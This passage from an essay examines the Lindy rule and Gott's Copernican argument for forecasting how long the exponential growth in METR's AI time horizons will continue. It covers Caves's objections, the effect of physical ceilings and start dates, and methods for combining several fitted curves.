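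Setting Y = 1 gives a probability of one half, so the median is seven more years. Alexander also calls this the average, which is wrong under this distribution. The chance that the trend lasts at least s more years is 7/(7 + s), and the average remaining time is the area under that curve, which is infinite because the curve falls so slowly.

Another version of the rule sets the average remaining time equal to the age, but Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the two versions are incompatible. Under the average version, a seven-year-old trend has a (7/(7 + s))² chance of lasting s more years. It therefore has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining time is only 2.9 years.

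### Gott's tests and Caves's objection

Gott came up with his argument in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. According to Caves (2000), *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Gott gave the wall a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports a larger test on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day Gott's 1993 paper appeared. His 95% range for each leader's remaining time in power ran from 1/39 to 39 times the time already served. By 2003, the range had been right in 295 of the 312 settled cases, or 94.6%.

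That is close to the stated rate, but the range for a seven-year-old trend runs from about two months to 273 years. Success on a range this wide is weak evidence for the 22% figure.

The physicist Carlton Caves objects that Gott's argument works only for someone who doesn't know the age of the process. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) explains that a forecaster who knows the age should start with a probability for each possible total duration T, rule out durations shorter than the present age, and rescale the rest. The result matches Gott's formula for every age only if the starting probabilities are proportional to 1/T², a distribution with no built-in time scale. Caves would therefore use Gott's formula only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale.

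Members of Caves's department owned 24 dogs, six of them more than ten years old. Gott's formula gave each of the six a 50% chance of living to twice its current age. To make the point, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six had died before reaching that age.

Gott replies that his rule applies to a dog picked at random from the group, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. He is right about the random dog, but a rule can be accurate across a group of mixed ages and still be badly wrong for a particular dog whose age is known. Someone forecasting AI progress is asking about one trend and has a rough idea of its age, so Gott's reply does little to justify using the rule there.

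Gott also says he wouldn't apply the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. AI forecasts may have a similar problem. People take an interest in a trend when it has recently become dramatic, so they may not be observing it at a random moment.

### When the rule is reasonable

Ord gives a more convincing reason to expect old trends to last. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending each year, but nobody knows what that chance is, and every value from zero up to some maximum seems equally likely. Each year the trend continues is evidence against the higher values. Eventually, the chance of surviving to age t becomes nearly proportional to 1/t, which is the median version of the rule. The trend's yearly chance of ending stays the same throughout, but the forecaster has learned that it is probably low.

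This reasoning holds only if the annual chance of ending could be arbitrarily close to zero. If that chance is known to exceed some minimum, the effect eventually fades. The effect also disappears if the chance of ending rises exponentially with age. Ord suggests this is why the rule doesn't hold for people in old age.

Exponential growth towards a physical limit could be a similar case. A quantity that doubled every seven months for 273 years, the top of Gott's range, would grow by a factor of about 10^141. No supply of chips or electricity could grow that much.

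A forecaster can combine the two defaults by ruling out durations that would require impossible growth. Suppose the seven-year-old trend doubles every seven months and can't grow more than a billionfold from here, so it must end within 17.5 years. Rescaling the remaining probabilities raises the chance that it ends within two years from 22% to 31% and cuts the median remaining time from seven years to 3.9. Even a distant limit noticeably changes the forecast, because the original rule gives so much weight to very long durations.

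### Which trend, and which change?

The result also depends on when the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative to 2019, but he also says the relevant period is the time since the trend last changed shape. METR's time horizons began growing faster in 2024, so by that definition the trend is only about two years old.

| Trend dated from | Median time left | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 2 years (average version) |
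|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

Restarting the clock at every bend could make another change always seem imminent. That is a fair reason to ignore small bends, but the rule provides no way to determine which bends are small.

Alexander's 22% is the chance of any change in the trend within two years, including acceleration, so it doesn't give the direction of the change. The trend in time horizons sped up, while the trend in aircraft speed records has both sped up and slowed down. If a forecaster thinks one change in three is a plateau, the chance of a plateau within two years is about 7%, but the forecaster needs a separate basis for the one-in-three estimate.

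A forecaster who knows nothing about the ceiling could apply Gott's rule to the level of a quantity instead of its age. The median ceiling would then be twice the current level, which Sandberg and colleagues call a reasonable guess "in a sense". But Gott's argument assumes that the current level is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the ceiling, and they point out that a sigmoid spends most of its time near one end or the other. On a logistic curve, rising from 40% to 60% of the ceiling takes only about 9% of the time needed to rise from 1% to 99%.

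The two applications also contradict each other. If a quantity doubles every seven months, it will reach twice its current level in seven months, while seven more years of growth would multiply it by about 4,100. The same claim of ignorance therefore gives a median of seven months when applied to level and seven years when applied to time. Sandberg and colleagues accept the rule for estimating the date of the inflection point when the starting date is known, but they advise caution and refer readers to Caves.

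### The burden of proof

Alexander uses the Lindy rule to shift the burden of proof onto people who claim that AI will never reach some worrying level. If they have a model of AI progress, he asks whether it accounts for data centre growth and better algorithms, and why it disagrees with existing models. If they treat progress as a black box, he asks why they don't expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

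The first demand is reasonable, but the second is weaker because the black-box answer depends heavily on the start date and the version of the rule. People confident that the trend will continue face the same burden, since the rule gives even odds of a change within seven years.

The rule counts against confident claims that a plateau is imminent. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and a working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, reaching a one-month horizon would take 2.2 years, and under the rule a trend dated from 2019 has a 76% chance of lasting that long. With a 4.3-month doubling time and a trend dated from 2024, it would take 1.4 years, and the chance is about 60%. The chance of eventually reaching a one-month horizon should be higher than either figure, because horizons could still reach that length after the trend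 slows or speeds up.

The mechanism behind AI progress is also partly known. For example, OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. By Caves's standard, a forecaster should use an identifiable time scale like this one instead of the Lindy rule.

### Combining several curves

A forecaster can keep several curves throughout the forecast instead of choosing one default. The first step is to write down the ceiling and its source, which may be a definition, a measured stock, an engineering limit or only the fit. If the fit is the only source, at least one other curve should have no ceiling. If the quantity is a percentage, every curve should stay below 100%.

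The forecaster should then fit all the curves to the same data, minimising the same measure of error. Since a close fit doesn't identify the right curve, the forecaster should also score them on later observations held back from the fitting, and repeat this with several cut-off dates. If there is enough data, the test should look as far ahead as the real forecast does, because the curve that predicts best over six months may not predict best over five years. Held-back data from before any slowdown can't rule out a distant ceiling, so a slightly worse score isn't a good reason to drop a curve.

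Simple algebra explains part of the advantage that Meade and Islam found in combined forecasts. For any set of forecasts with equal weights,

(average forecast − outcome)² = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose two curves predict 100 and 200, and the outcome is 160. Their squared errors are 3,600 and 1,600, which average 2,600. The average of the two forecasts, 150, has a squared error of 100, which is 2,600 minus the forecasts' variance of 2,500. The squared error of the average forecast can never exceed the average squared error of its members, though it can exceed that of the best member. Averaging helps least when all the curves miss in the same direction by similar amounts, which is likely if their ceilings are all too low.

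The scale used for averaging also matters. The five continuations in the first section ranged from 200 to 102,400 after ten years. Their ordinary average is about 21,700, far above four of the five. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 2,500, and the median is 1,994. Either is a more sensible central forecast for a quantity that might grow exponentially, but neither shows how widely the five forecasts vary.

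The forecaster should therefore publish the individual forecasts and their weights as well as the combined forecast. This is especially important when one curve never reaches the forecast level, because the dates then have no meaningful average. For the four curves in the reanalysis of METR's data, a useful summary would give the dates from the three unbounded curves and the probability assigned to the saturating one, and explain that this probability was a judgement.
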